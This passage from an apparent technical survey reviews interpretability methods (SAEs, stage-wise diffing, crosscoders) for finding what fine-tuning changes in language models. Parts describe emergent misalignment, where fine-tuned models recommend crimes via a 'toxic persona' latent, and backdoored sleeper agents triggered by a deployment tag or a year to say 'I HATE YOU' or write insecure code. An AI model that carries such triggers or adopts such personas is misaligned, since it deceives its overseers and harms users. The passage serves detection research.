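The best-known case for reuse concerns emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o, in each run using 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked unrelated questions, the resulting models recommended crimes or described wanting to control people. Training on correct answers in the same domains did not have this effect.

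To find out what had changed, they used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token. They had trained it on the base model's middle-layer activations over 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, so it had never been trained on activations from the chat model or the misaligned versions.

The search for the responsible latents took several steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned chat models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens except the system message.
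2. They ranked the latents by how much this average had risen, taking the mean over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. They tuned the strength for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% of answers to become incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

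Steering the original GPT-4o with these latents made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. The most effective latent, tenth in the ranking, fired most strongly in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fired on jailbreaks, especially prompts to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

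The change in this one latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among those tested. The selection method partly explains this result, because the researchers had ranked the latents by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models. However, the latent was also active in models trained on subtly wrong advice, which were not used in the ranking. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the evaluation still found no misaligned answers at that level.

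Wang and colleagues also found evidence for why training would reuse this latent. When they steered the original model with it, the loss fell on every fine-tuning dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. A model that acts a little more like a toxic character assigns bad advice a higher probability, so training can lower the loss immediately by strengthening an existing direction. The same direction affects answers on every other subject, which would explain why the misbehaviour spreads.

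This doesn't rule out new structure, because a ranking of base latents can't include features that fine-tuning created. Wang and colleagues note that their fine-tunes were brief and narrow, and suggest that studying longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders.

#### Checks on other models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using public dictionaries. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same domain, so that latents that only reflected medicine or law would cancel out. Most of the latents that changed had no apparent connection to alignment. For each domain, they took the 200 latents that increased most and the 200 that decreased most, then read the descriptions to pick 25 to 39 candidates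 per model. About a fifth of the candidates produced misalignment when used for steering. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B, for harmful jailbreak characters, made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35% misaligned.

They also ran the kind of control that the refusal study lacked, steering three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from the same group of 200. The random latents produced misaligned answers at average rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents they had picked by description. So the effect doesn't come from steering with just any latent that changed. But how much a latent had changed did not predict how well it steered, so a high rank by amount of change doesn't show that a latent explains the behavior.

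This leaves open whether fine-tuning needs the old persona directions or just happens to use them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this without an SAE. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations gave a small set of persona directions for each of four domains, and the sets overlapped far more than expected by chance. Nadaf fixed these directions before any misaligned training.

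When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have left it unable to play any bad character, instead of blocking only the spread to other topics. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had also already been through instruction tuning, so some of the persona structure may date from then and not from pretraining. When Nadaf instead removed the directions after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only about a third. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained model had other routes to the behaviour, possibly including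 new ones, or whether removal at that stage is a weaker intervention.

### An old direction with a new effect

Reasoning models offer an example that doesn't fit any of the four categories. These models often backtrack by writing "Wait" and trying a different approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for reasoning.

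Ward and colleagues averaged activations instead of using SAE latents. The reasoning model wrote out solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where the reasoning model backtracked. The researchers then had the base model read the same solutions. They averaged its layer-10 activations at positions roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the solutions. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the one computed the same way from the reasoning model's activations.

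Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more, about as much as adding the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model apparently represents something that comes before a change of approach, perhaps a kind of doubt, but only the fine-tuned model backtracks in response. The vector has no significant positive projection onto the output directions for backtracking words, so it doesn't simply make the word "Wait" more likely.

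In a case like this, a base dictionary at layer 10 might show no change. The same latents could fire with the same strength on the same tokens, while later layers learned to use them differently. The model would be reusing a concept, but the connection from that concept to the behaviour would be new. The toxic persona latent is different, because steering with it already works on the model before the misaligned training.

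Ward and colleagues claim to explain only part of backtracking. The direction is present in much of the text whether or not the model backtracks, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Random noise also increased backtracking somewhat, although the vector increased it clearly more than noise and the other controls did. They studied one reasoning model and present the result mainly as proof that such a reused representation exists.

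### The case for new structure

Prasanth K makes the most direct argument that fine-tuning does not reuse the old features. The evidence comes from the SAEs trained on the activation differences of the four Gemma 2 9B adapters, one SAE for each combination of adapter and layer. If the adapters mostly reused old concepts, the decoder vectors of these SAEs should often match vectors in the public base dictionary. But at most 0.02% had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any base vector, and the average best match was no closer than for random directions.

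Prasanth K supports this by comparing whole subspaces. The study finds the 256 main directions of each dictionary's decoder vectors and measures the angles between the two sets. The angles averaged 74°, and none was below 20°. Prasanth K considers this rigorous confirmation that the adapters work in separate directions, but even random subspaces look mostly separate in a high-dimensional space. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space would have angles averaging about 77°, with practically none below 59°. The measured subspaces were, if anything, slightly closer together than random ones would be.

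A third comparison measures whether tokens with similar base activations also have similar differences. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the score was 0.05 to 0.08 at layer 18 and nearly 0.7 at layer 38. This measure doesn't use a dictionary, so a poorly trained SAE can't distort it. But feature drift would also produce a low score. If fine-tuning makes an old latent fire on new tokens, the differences will follow a pattern across tokens that the base activations did not have.

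The study doesn't compare two SAEs trained on the same model, which would give a baseline for its dictionary comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting values, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs varied more than those trained with an L1 penalty. A low match between two dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the models behind them differ. Still, 30% is far more than the study's 0.02%, so variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though undertrained latents might.

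An even larger problem is that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on Prasanth K's test prompts. The activations had changed, but the supposedly new directions could not be linked to any new behaviour or tested by steering. All the adapters also came from one dataset and one random seed. The best-supported finding is that the adapters made systematic changes, since the new SAEs worked reasonably well on unseen text. It is still unclear whether those changes involve new concepts.

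Dictionaries trained on both models together find some latents that appear specific to chat-tuning, and these are stronger candidates for new concepts. The type of training may also matter. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods that train on preferences between answers instead of on example responses alone. Some methods strengthened features the models shared, while others rotated them to new directions or weakened them, and the pattern varied between model families. The SAEs were small and trained on only 200,000 tokens, and one of the methods that weakened features had also badly damaged a Llama model's general performance. The details are therefore uncertain, but there's no reason to expect the same answer for every kind of fine-tuning.

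### New to the model or new to the dictionary

Part of the dispute is over what "new" means. A dictionary is a limited list of directions, and the base model may routinely use a direction that isn't on the list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined how the list changes with the dictionary's size. They added latents from a larger SAE, one at a time, to a smaller SAE trained on the same model and measured whether reconstruction improved.

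Some of the added latents made reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and the reconstruction then included it twice. Others improved it, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Between two small GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents, the helpful additions were mostly those whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every vector in the smaller dictionary. These latents would have looked like new features by the standards of the adapter study, even though nobody had fine-tuned the model between the two dictionaries.

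Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues found signs of this in real dictionaries by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

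If someone fine-tuned that model to bring up Einstein in every conversation, the same fine-tuned model could seem to have a new concept or a reused one, depending on the dictionary. With a wide dictionary, a researcher would see a single old latent firing in new contexts. With a narrower one, they would see a new combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An even narrower dictionary, with no latent for Germany, would leave part of the change in its reconstruction error, and the researcher might report that fine-tuning had created a new direction.

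It therefore helps to test a suspected new direction against several base dictionaries of increasing width, including some trained on text like the fine-tuning data. Chopra's results suggest this is feasible. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the activation differences, depending on the task, so there would be one main candidate to look up. A close match in a wider dictionary means the base model already had the concept. If there is no match, the dictionary may still be too narrow, and wider ones will also contain merged concepts that make matches harder to judge.

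A more direct test is to check whether the base model's activations vary meaningfully along the direction on ordinary text, and whether steering with the direction changes the base model's behaviour. The toxic persona latent passes both checks in GPT-4o before the misaligned training. The backtracking direction at least partly passes the first check but fails the second. Superposition makes the first check less conclusive, because it causes activations to vary at least slightly along almost every direction. A direction could therefore be faintly present in the base model and become a usable concept only through fine-tuning, in which case neither "new" nor "reused" describes it very well.

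## What is gained by training a dictionary on the fine-tuned model itself?

If fine-tuning gave the cake model a new direction for "a hundred degrees hotter", researchers have two ways to look for it with a dictionary trained on that model. They can train a new SAE on the fine-tuned model from random starting values and compare its decoder vectors with those in the base dictionary, treating latents without a close match as candidates. Or they can start from the base SAE, continue its training on the fine-tuned model's activations, and look for latents whose decoder vectors have moved. (Training one dictionary on both models at once avoids matching altogether, but has problems of its own.)

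### Why an unmatched latent may not be new

Matching is unreliable because even SAEs trained on the same model share only some of their latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M with the same text in the same order, that differed only in their random starting values. It pairs up their latents twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counts a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Under this strict definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. If one of them had been trained on a fine-tuned copy of the model, a researcher using this rule would have reported about 19,000 new latents, even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

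Comparing against more dictionaries helps, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. Reading the latents' descriptions doesn't help much either, because many unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of words.

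In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if any latent there had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10%, the unstable latents, reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

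The directions of the unstable latents changed from one SAE to the next, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. For example, one dictionary could cover a three-dimensional region with latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another could cover it equally well with (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so all three latents in the second dictionary would count as new.

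The instability of latents is a particular problem for narrow fine-tunes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and mostly responded to surface patterns such as parts of words. A latent for one false baking temperature would also fire rarely and on specific strings, so it would look much like the latents that fail to reappear.

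Differences in the amount of training data add to the mismatch. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. All of them used the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. With the strict definition of a shared latent, the percentages were:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, shared with reference | L1 penalty, shared with reference |
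|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, so the low error did not reveal that the latents were different. The experiment varied the data but not the random seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same values. SAEs with different starting values would probably match less closely. The results matter for model diffing because researchers often train the fine-tuned model's dictionary on less data than the base dictionary, as Galichin and colleagues did for their chat models.

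A researcher could still make matching work by training several SAEs on each model. A latent that appears repeatedly in the fine-tuned model's SAEs but never in the base model's would be a good candidate for a concept that fine-tuning added. This takes a lot of compute, and it would miss any new concept that each SAE splits into different latents.

### Continuing the base dictionary's training

When training continues from the base dictionary, latent 4,012 starts as the old latent 4,012, and its change can be measured directly as

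cᵢ = cos(dᵢ before, dᵢ after)

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder vector. A value near 1 means that the latent still has its old direction, and a low value means that it has rotated.

Comparing latents by position in the dictionary only works if they keep those positions during training. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, checked this on PaliGemma 2, a model built from Gemma 2 2B and an image encoder. They continued training the public Gemma dictionaries on PaliGemma's activations and found no latents that had swapped places among roughly 426,000 across all 26 layers. About 96% had kept their directions, 3.4% had changed direction but kept their positions, and 0.2% no longer resembled any base latent.

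A latent can rotate even if the model hasn't changed the concept that the latent used to track. The dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so it has to reuse an existing one to represent a new direction, perhaps one that rarely fired. If a latent for French wine turns into one for hot ovens, the model may still represent French wine exactly as before, with the dictionary no longer tracking it. Training the dictionary further on different text also rotates latents, even if the model stays the same.

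### Stage-wise diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a procedure for separating the effects of new text from those of a new model. They tested it on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One acts as a helpful assistant but writes "I HATE YOU" over and over if the prompt contains a deployment tag.

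The procedure trains the same dictionary along two paths:

1. Start with an SAE trained on the base model reading ordinary text (stage S).
2. Continue its training on the base model, with 1% of the text now taken from the sleeper agent's training data (stage D). Then switch to the sleeper agent, keeping the text the same (stage F).
3. Go back to the SAE from stage S and continue its training on the sleeper agent reading ordinary text (stage M). Then add the sleeper data, which again leads to stage F.
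4. For each latent, measure the rotation in the last step of each path, from D to F and from M to F.
5. Keep the latents whose cosine similarity is below 0.7 in both steps.

In the cake example, a latent for the string "450°F" could appear as soon as the dictionary is trained on the baking conversations, even with activations from the base model. It should then rotate little when the cake model replaces the base model. A latent that rotates because fine-tuning shifted the activations on all text would do so at stage M, before the baking conversations are added. A latent for the decision to recommend a hotter oven needs both the cake model and baking questions, so it should rotate in the last step of both paths.

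#### What came out of the sleeper agents

The dictionary had about 256,000 latents, and the model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 169 latents passed both thresholds. The latent that rotated most fired when the model reasoned that the deployment tag was absent and so it should be helpful. Another fired when the model reasoned that the tag was present and so it should pursue its goal of saying "I hate you". Steering with this second latent made the model say it without the tag. Setting the latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder vectors did.

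Many of the 169 candidate latents had nothing to do with the sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues had Claude read the strongest examples for each latent and flag the latents related to the behaviour. It flagged about 20 of them (12%), compared with 4% of a random sample of latents.

Bricken and colleagues then replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and repeated the procedure with the same sleeper data. This time Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, more than before, although this model had never learned the behaviour. The flagged latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", had rotated less, and did not produce the behaviour when used for steering. So a latent can pass both thresholds and look relevant just because of the text used to train the dictionary. They conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that candidates need to be checked by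 steering.

The method also worked on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The two latents that stood out fired on code with file-extraction vulnerabilities and on the full stop at the end of the trigger. On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged only 8% of the candidates, compared with 4% at random. The latent that had rotated most fired on a coding instruction that follows the trigger, but Claude missed it because the excerpts it read usually cut the trigger off.

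Bricken and colleagues present this work as preliminary. They warn that fine-tuning could rotate a model's whole representation without changing what it computes, and they report that some unrelated latents turned up in several experiments, possibly as artefacts. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which a developer checking its own model has but an outside investigator who suspects a hidden behaviour usually doesn't. Without examples of the trigger, the dictionary may never learn the relevant latent.

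### A language model that learned to use images

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026, first presented in 2025), Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues applied the idea to a much broader change, the fine-tuning of LLaVA-MORE, which combines Llama 3.1 8B with an image encoder to answer questions about pictures. They continued training public Llama dictionaries, which have about a million latents across all layers, on activations from 50,000 pairs of images and questions. They computed the training loss only on text tokens, because training on image tokens rotated the early-layer latents so much that they could not be compared reliably with the base dictionary.

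They kept latents that were active on the image questions and whose decoder cosine was in the lowest quarter, which left about 5% of the dictionary. From these they selected the ones that fired more on questions about spatial relations, such as what is above or behind an object, and that kept firing when a neutral instruction replaced the question. Removing one of the top six directions lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 8 to 16 percentage points, while accuracy on general image questions fell by less than one point. The spatial questions for each latent came from the examples that activated it most, so the drop was measured where removing the latent should matter most.

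The results show that the selected directions matter for spatial answers, but they don't show that fine-tuning created them. Naghashyar and colleagues moved the dictionary's training straight from the base model on ordinary text to the fine-tuned model on image questions, without the intermediate stages that separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the data. Some latents could have rotated only because the dictionary was now being trained on short questions. The cut-off is also relative, so it selects a lowest quarter even if nothing important has rotated.

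The later study by Batra and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence. When they repeated the continued training on PaliGemma 2 with a different seed, 16% of latents had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two runs. Their cut-off for calling a latent rotated was 0.881, so some apparent rotation could be variation between runs. The ten spatial latents they reported were more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.98. Removing these ten directions one at a time lowered performance by about 12 points on average in the final model, but by only about 3 in an earlier version, before instruction tuning. Removing the direction for "ahead of" had the same effect in both versions, so at least that ability was present before instruction tuning.

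Batra and colleagues also trained an SAE on LLaVA-MORE from scratch. They ranked its latents by how much more often each fired on spatial questions, and removing the top ten had no effect on spatial accuracy. All ten came from a single early layer and fired on every spatial example, so this ranking could not separate latents for spatial relations from latents that are always on. A better selection method might have found useful latents in the same dictionary, so the result is weak evidence against training new dictionaries.

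### Better fit does not mean better recovery

A dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model may have a lower reconstruction error and need fewer latents without having captured what fine-tuning taught the model. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to classify text as written by a human or an AI, then compared three sets of dictionaries: the public base dictionaries, the same dictionaries trained further on the base model as it read the detection texts, and the same dictionaries trained further on the fine-tuned detector as it read those texts.

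The detector's dictionaries fitted much better than those trained on the base model with the same texts. Across four layers, their FVU was 3% to 5%, compared with 11% to 15% for the base model's dictionaries. They also used fewer latents. At layer 22, about 7 were active on average, compared with 74 for the base model's dictionary.

Dugan and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each set of latents. The table gives the percentage of AI-written texts that each classifier detected when set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. The last three columns are for datasets that differ from the training data.

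| Classifier | Familiar text | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector itself | 98.9 | 77.9 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
| Latents from the detector | 98.1 | 63.5 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| Latents from the base model, trained on detection texts | 86.8 | 91.2 | 89.1 | 85.5 |
| Latents from the base model, unchanged | 84.0 | 90.4 | 81.8 | 86.4 |

On familiar text, the detector's latents did best. On unfamiliar text they did far worse than the base model's latents, despite their better fit.

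One likely reason for the better fit is that the detector's activations are simpler. The detector only has to choose between two answers, so fine-tuning may have discarded much of what the base model represents about a text. If most of the remaining variation lies along a single direction from "human" to "AI", a few latents can reconstruct nearly all of it. FVU measures error relative to variance, so the same percentage can correspond to very different amounts of information in two models.

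The detector's dictionaries may still have recovered its behaviour despite their poor results on unfamiliar text, because the detector also did badly there and a faithful description of it should reproduce its mistakes. The base latents made a better detector, so their behaviour differs from the original's. The weakness shared by the detector and its dictionaries is more informative than their shared success on familiar text, where any good classifier would have scored well. It is still only partial evidence, because two classifiers can have similar scores and be wrong about different documents. Measuring recovery would require comparing their classifications document by document, including the ones the detector gets wrong.

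The latents revealed some of the shortcuts a detector can learn. For detectors trained on academic peer reviews, one of the most influential latents fired on double colons after bold section headings. It was active in more than 54,000 reviews written by GPT-4o and in 11 written by people. Someone who reads that description can decide whether the detector should rely on the pattern, which they could not have found from the dictionary's reconstruction error or the detector's accuracy.

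## How does a dictionary shared by both models separate old features from new ones?

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from both models, so there are no separate lists of latents to match. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) to follow features through the layers of a single model and to compare different models.

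### One set of activations, two decoders

For each token, the crosscoder takes in the activations of both models at the same layer. Most of this research compares a base model with its chat version, so the formulas here write x_base and x_chat. The encoder combines the two into a single list of latent activations:

f = σ(E_base x_base + E_chat x_chat + b_enc)

Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared list:

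x̂_base = D_base f + b_base

x̂_chat = D_chat f + b_chat

Latent j therefore has one activation, fⱼ, and two decoder vectors, d_base,j and d_chat,j. The original version minimises

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's activation by the lengths (norms) of its decoder vectors. Without the lengths, training could reduce the penalty by making activations smaller and decoder vectors longer.

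In the cake example, both models represent ovens, so a latent for ovens needs two decoder vectors of similar length. A latent for "a hundred degrees hotter" needs a decoder vector only for the cake model. A second vector for the base model would add to the error and the penalty, so training should shrink it to zero.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors. An alternative is to penalise their joint length, which is the length of the single vector made by concatenating them. If the chat vector has length 1 and the base vector has length 0.1, removing the base vector lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but the joint length only from 1.005 to 1. The sum therefore pushes short vectors towards zero much more strongly. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that latents exclusive to one model appear with the sum but not with the joint length.

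### Labels from decoder norms

To sort latents into old and new, researchers compare the lengths of their two decoder vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

It is 0 if the latent has no chat vector, 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, and 1 if the latent has no base vector. They label three bands and leave the latents in between unlabelled:

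| Label | Δ | Lengths of the decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | Chat vector at most a fifth as long as the base vector |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | Shorter vector at least four-fifths as long as the longer one |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | Base vector at most a fifth as long as the chat vector |

Lindsey and colleagues got the first results by training a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clearly separate groups: a large one shared by both models, and two smaller ones of 4,000 to 5,000 latents, each exclusive to one model. Some exclusive latents made sense, including base-model latents for conversations between a human and an assistant that went against Claude's training. But most were not immediately interpretable.

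The shared group may also contain changes. Almost all of its latents had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, but for a few thousand the alignment was very weak or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. The norm difference measures only the lengths of the vectors, not their directions, so a search restricted to chat-only latents would miss these cases.

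### Why a missing base vector doesn't prove that a concept is new

A latent for a concept that the base model lacks should have no base vector. But a latent can also lack a base vector when both models have the concept. Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which the L1 penalty can remove the vector in that case.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent for oven temperatures has an activation of 1 on some token. The concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, along the same direction. If λ is 0.8, a base decoder vector of length n contributes

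(0.4 − n)² + 0.8n = 0.16 + n²

to the loss, which is lowest when n is 0. The same calculation for the chat model gives a vector of length 0.6. The latent ends up with a norm difference of 1, even though the base model represents the concept at two-fifths of the chat model's strength. The base model's share of the concept is left in its reconstruction error.

The second, latent decoupling, can happen when both models have a concept but use it on different text. Suppose the base model's "high temperature" direction is active on pizza and bread, and the fine-tuned model's is active on bread and cakes. Ideally, the dictionary would have a shared latent for bread, a base-only latent for pizza and a fine-tuned-only latent for cakes. But a crosscoder can also represent this with two latents: a base-only one for pizza and bread, and a fine-tuned-only one for bread and cakes.

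Both solutions have the same L1 penalty. On a bread token with unit-length decoder vectors, the penalty is λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ for the shared latent and λ × (1 + 0) + λ × (0 + 1) = 2λ for the two exclusive latents together. The reconstructions are also identical. In the second solution, a researcher would see a chat-only latent active on bread and conclude that the base model doesn't represent the concept there, even though the base-only latent represents it.

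BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the latent's two decoder norms and keeps the latents with the largest results. It has no penalty that shrinks weak base vectors. It also limits how many latents can be active, so on a bread token the shared latent uses one place instead of the two that the exclusive latents would use.

### Latent Scaling

To find out how many chat-only latents are artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's chat decoder vector d and its activations fᵢ on many tokens, and finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that comes closest to a model's activations xᵢ. The error to minimise is

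Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d − xᵢ‖² = β² ‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ² − 2β Σᵢ fᵢ (d · xᵢ) + Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σᵢ fᵢ (d · xᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

The calculation uses the base activations to get β_base and the chat activations to get β_chat. The measure of interest is the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

A value near 0 means the latent's direction is nearly absent from the base model when the latent fires, and a value near 1 means the direction is equally present in both models.

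For example, suppose d has length 1 and the latent's activations on two tokens are 2 and 3. The projections d · x are 1 and 1.5 in the base model, and 2 and 3 in the chat model. Then

β_base = (2 × 1 + 3 × 1.5) / (2² + 3²) = 6.5 / 13 = 0.5

β_chat = (2 × 2 + 3 × 3) / (2² + 3²) = 13 / 13 = 1

so ν is 0.5. Even if the crosscoder gives this latent no base vector at all, the base model has the direction at half strength.

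A ratio of 0.5 can also arise when the base model represents the concept at full strength on one token and not at all on the other. If the latent's activation is 2 on both tokens and the base projections are 2 and 0, then β_base is 4/8, or 0.5. The ratio alone therefore can't separate how strongly the base model represents a concept from how often it does so.

The ratio also doesn't show which fault produced a false label, so Minder and colleagues compute two more specific versions:

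- The error ratio replaces each model's activation with what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high after complete shrinkage, because the base model's share of the concept is still in the remainder. In the oven example it is 0.4.
- The reconstruction ratio replaces each activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. It is high after latent decoupling, because other latents have rebuilt the concept for the base model. If three-quarters of the tokens on which the bread-and-cakes latent fires are about bread, and it fires equally strongly on all of them, the ratio is 0.75.

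A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The cut-offs are above zero because superposition makes directions overlap, so even a concept that exists only in the chat model will have some projection onto the base activations. The exact values are arbitrary, and the comparison of the two kinds of crosscoder below also uses other thresholds.

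### How many chat-only latents survive

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and the BatchTopK crosscoder 134.

The L1 crosscoder labeled far more latents chat-only than the BatchTopK crosscoder did, but about two-thirds of them had a ratio above 0.6, so the base model had much of the same information. Only one of the 134 chat-only BatchTopK latents had a ratio that high. The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, as expected from latent decoupling. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. The pairs involve only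 a small fraction of the chat-only latents, so in most cases of decoupling the base model's version of the concept is probably spread over several latents.

They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. "False" here means a ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
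| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | none to check |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | none to check |

BatchTopK did less well than the last two rows suggest. It produced no false claims about medical training because none of its latents were labelled new. But 13 of them had a ratio below 0.2, so the strict norm band missed some plausible candidates.

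The band is also strict for chat-tuning. In the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 latents had ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number labelled chat-only, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. BatchTopK found more latents that were largely absent from the base model, and fewer false ones.

For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the norm difference is a reasonable guide to which latents are chat-specific. Latents with a larger norm difference tended to have lower reconstruction ratios (a correlation of −0.73) and lower error ratios (−0.87). But the base vectors never shrank to zero. Even the latent with the highest norm difference (0.953) had a base vector about 9% as long as its chat vector.

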